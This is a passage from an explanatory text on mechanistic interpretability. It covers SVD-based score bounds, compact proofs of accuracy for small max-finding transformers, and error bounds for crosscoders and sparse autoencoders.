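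This worst case requires the two keys to point in opposite directions. If they are perpendicular, the distance between them is smaller by a factor of √2, and the odds change by a factor of at most about 3.9. For random queries and keys, if 40 dropped pairs all have singular values of 0.01, the typical change in the scaled score is only about 0.008, some 120 times smaller than the bound. But a trained model's vectors are not random, and in Pythia-160M small singular values often supply the largest contributions. The actual change for a given head lies somewhere between the random estimate and the bound, and finding it requires data or a better understanding of the head.

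### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used proofs about models' performance to measure how well they understood the models. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63, then tried to prove lower bounds on each model's accuracy. The models had one layer, one attention head, a 32-dimensional residual stream and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

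Gross and colleagues multiplied the embeddings into the QK matrix to get a table of scores between tokens, then applied SVD to it. The largest singular value was about 7,800, and the next was about 13. All the entries of the top query vector were nearly equal, so the scores hardly depended on the query token. The entries of the top key vector rose with the size of the number, and each integer received on average about 3.4 times as much attention as the one below it. The head therefore finds the maximum by attending to the largest number, which the OV matrix mostly copies to the output.

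To prove a bound, Gross and colleagues wrote a program that computes a number from a model's weights, along with a mathematical argument that this number can never exceed the model's accuracy. Wherever the program skips part of the model's computation, it assumes the worst possible result for that part. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (%) | Operations, about |
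|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 99.92 | 2^47 |
| Separate the attention, copying and direct paths | 95.3 | 2^25 |
| Use the explanation to cover fewer cases | 70.2 | 2^21 |
| Also approximate the score table at low rank | 67.5 | 2^22 |
| The same, with only SVD to bound the error | 28.4 | 2^22 |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. It uses a convexity argument to show that if the model is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must be right on a whole group of sequences. Even shorter proofs have to treat more of the model's computation as unknown, and their guarantees are much weaker.

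The last two rows show how much a general bound on singular values can weaken a guarantee. Softmax depends only on differences between scores in the same row of the score table, so Gross and colleagues bounded the largest such difference. This gave a guarantee of 67.5%, compared with 28.4% from SVD alone. For the direct path from the last token to the output, the general bound lowered the guarantee much further, from 63.3% to about 0.0003%. The low-rank step did not shorten the proof at this size, but the computation it needs grows linearly with the vocabulary, while the computation for the full score table grows quadratically.

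The guarantees also tended to be tighter for models that the explanation fitted better, meaning those whose score tables were closer to rank 1, even among proofs of the same kind and length. For the plain SVD proofs, the ratio of the first two singular values accounted for about 41% of the variation in tightness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any method, with tightness measuring accuracy and length measuring simplicity.

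The main obstacle to longer chains of reasoning is bounding how individually small errors combine. Approximating the finished score table at rank 1 worked well. But when Gross and colleagues separately approximated each of the matrices that make up the table, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't add up in practice. The proofs also assume that every sequence is equally likely. A different distribution would need its own calculation, and nobody can write down the distribution of ordinary text.

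### Bounds for learned features

Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a dictionary whose features reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. If a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor K, then

error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from the layer.

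If each of 12 layers can at most double an error (K = 2), an initial error of 0.001 could grow to about 4 even if no layer added any error of its own. The bounds obtained so far are informative for individual MLP layers but not for a whole model.

Part of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. In a 33-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, the largest feature supplied on average 30% of each neuron's total input from features. A penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92% with an increase of about 25%. A proof could then ignore more of the smaller features, though each step would still be an approximation. By contrast, a bilinear layer has an exact formula for the interaction between any two features.

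Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead bound how far an SAE or transcoder can depart from the model it describes. They first replaced single words with synonyms and compared the 20 most active features before and after. For GPT-2's SAEs, the overlap in the worst layer was 0.27, so roughly eight or nine of the 20 remained. GPT-2's transcoders were more stable, with an overlap of 0.70. The SAE may not account for all of these changes, because the model's next-token prediction also changed for 21% of the one-word replacements.

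They then used formal verification to compute an error limit that holds throughout a region of activations around each sentence. Retraining one GPT-2 SAE to account for this limit reduced the limit by about 90%. They also tested whether the 20 most active features would remain among the most active throughout the region, but they could guarantee this for only two or three. Verifiers cannot yet follow a set of inputs through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff built each layer's region from activations they had observed. The guarantee does not cover every rewording of the sentence, because an untested rewording may produce activations outside the region.
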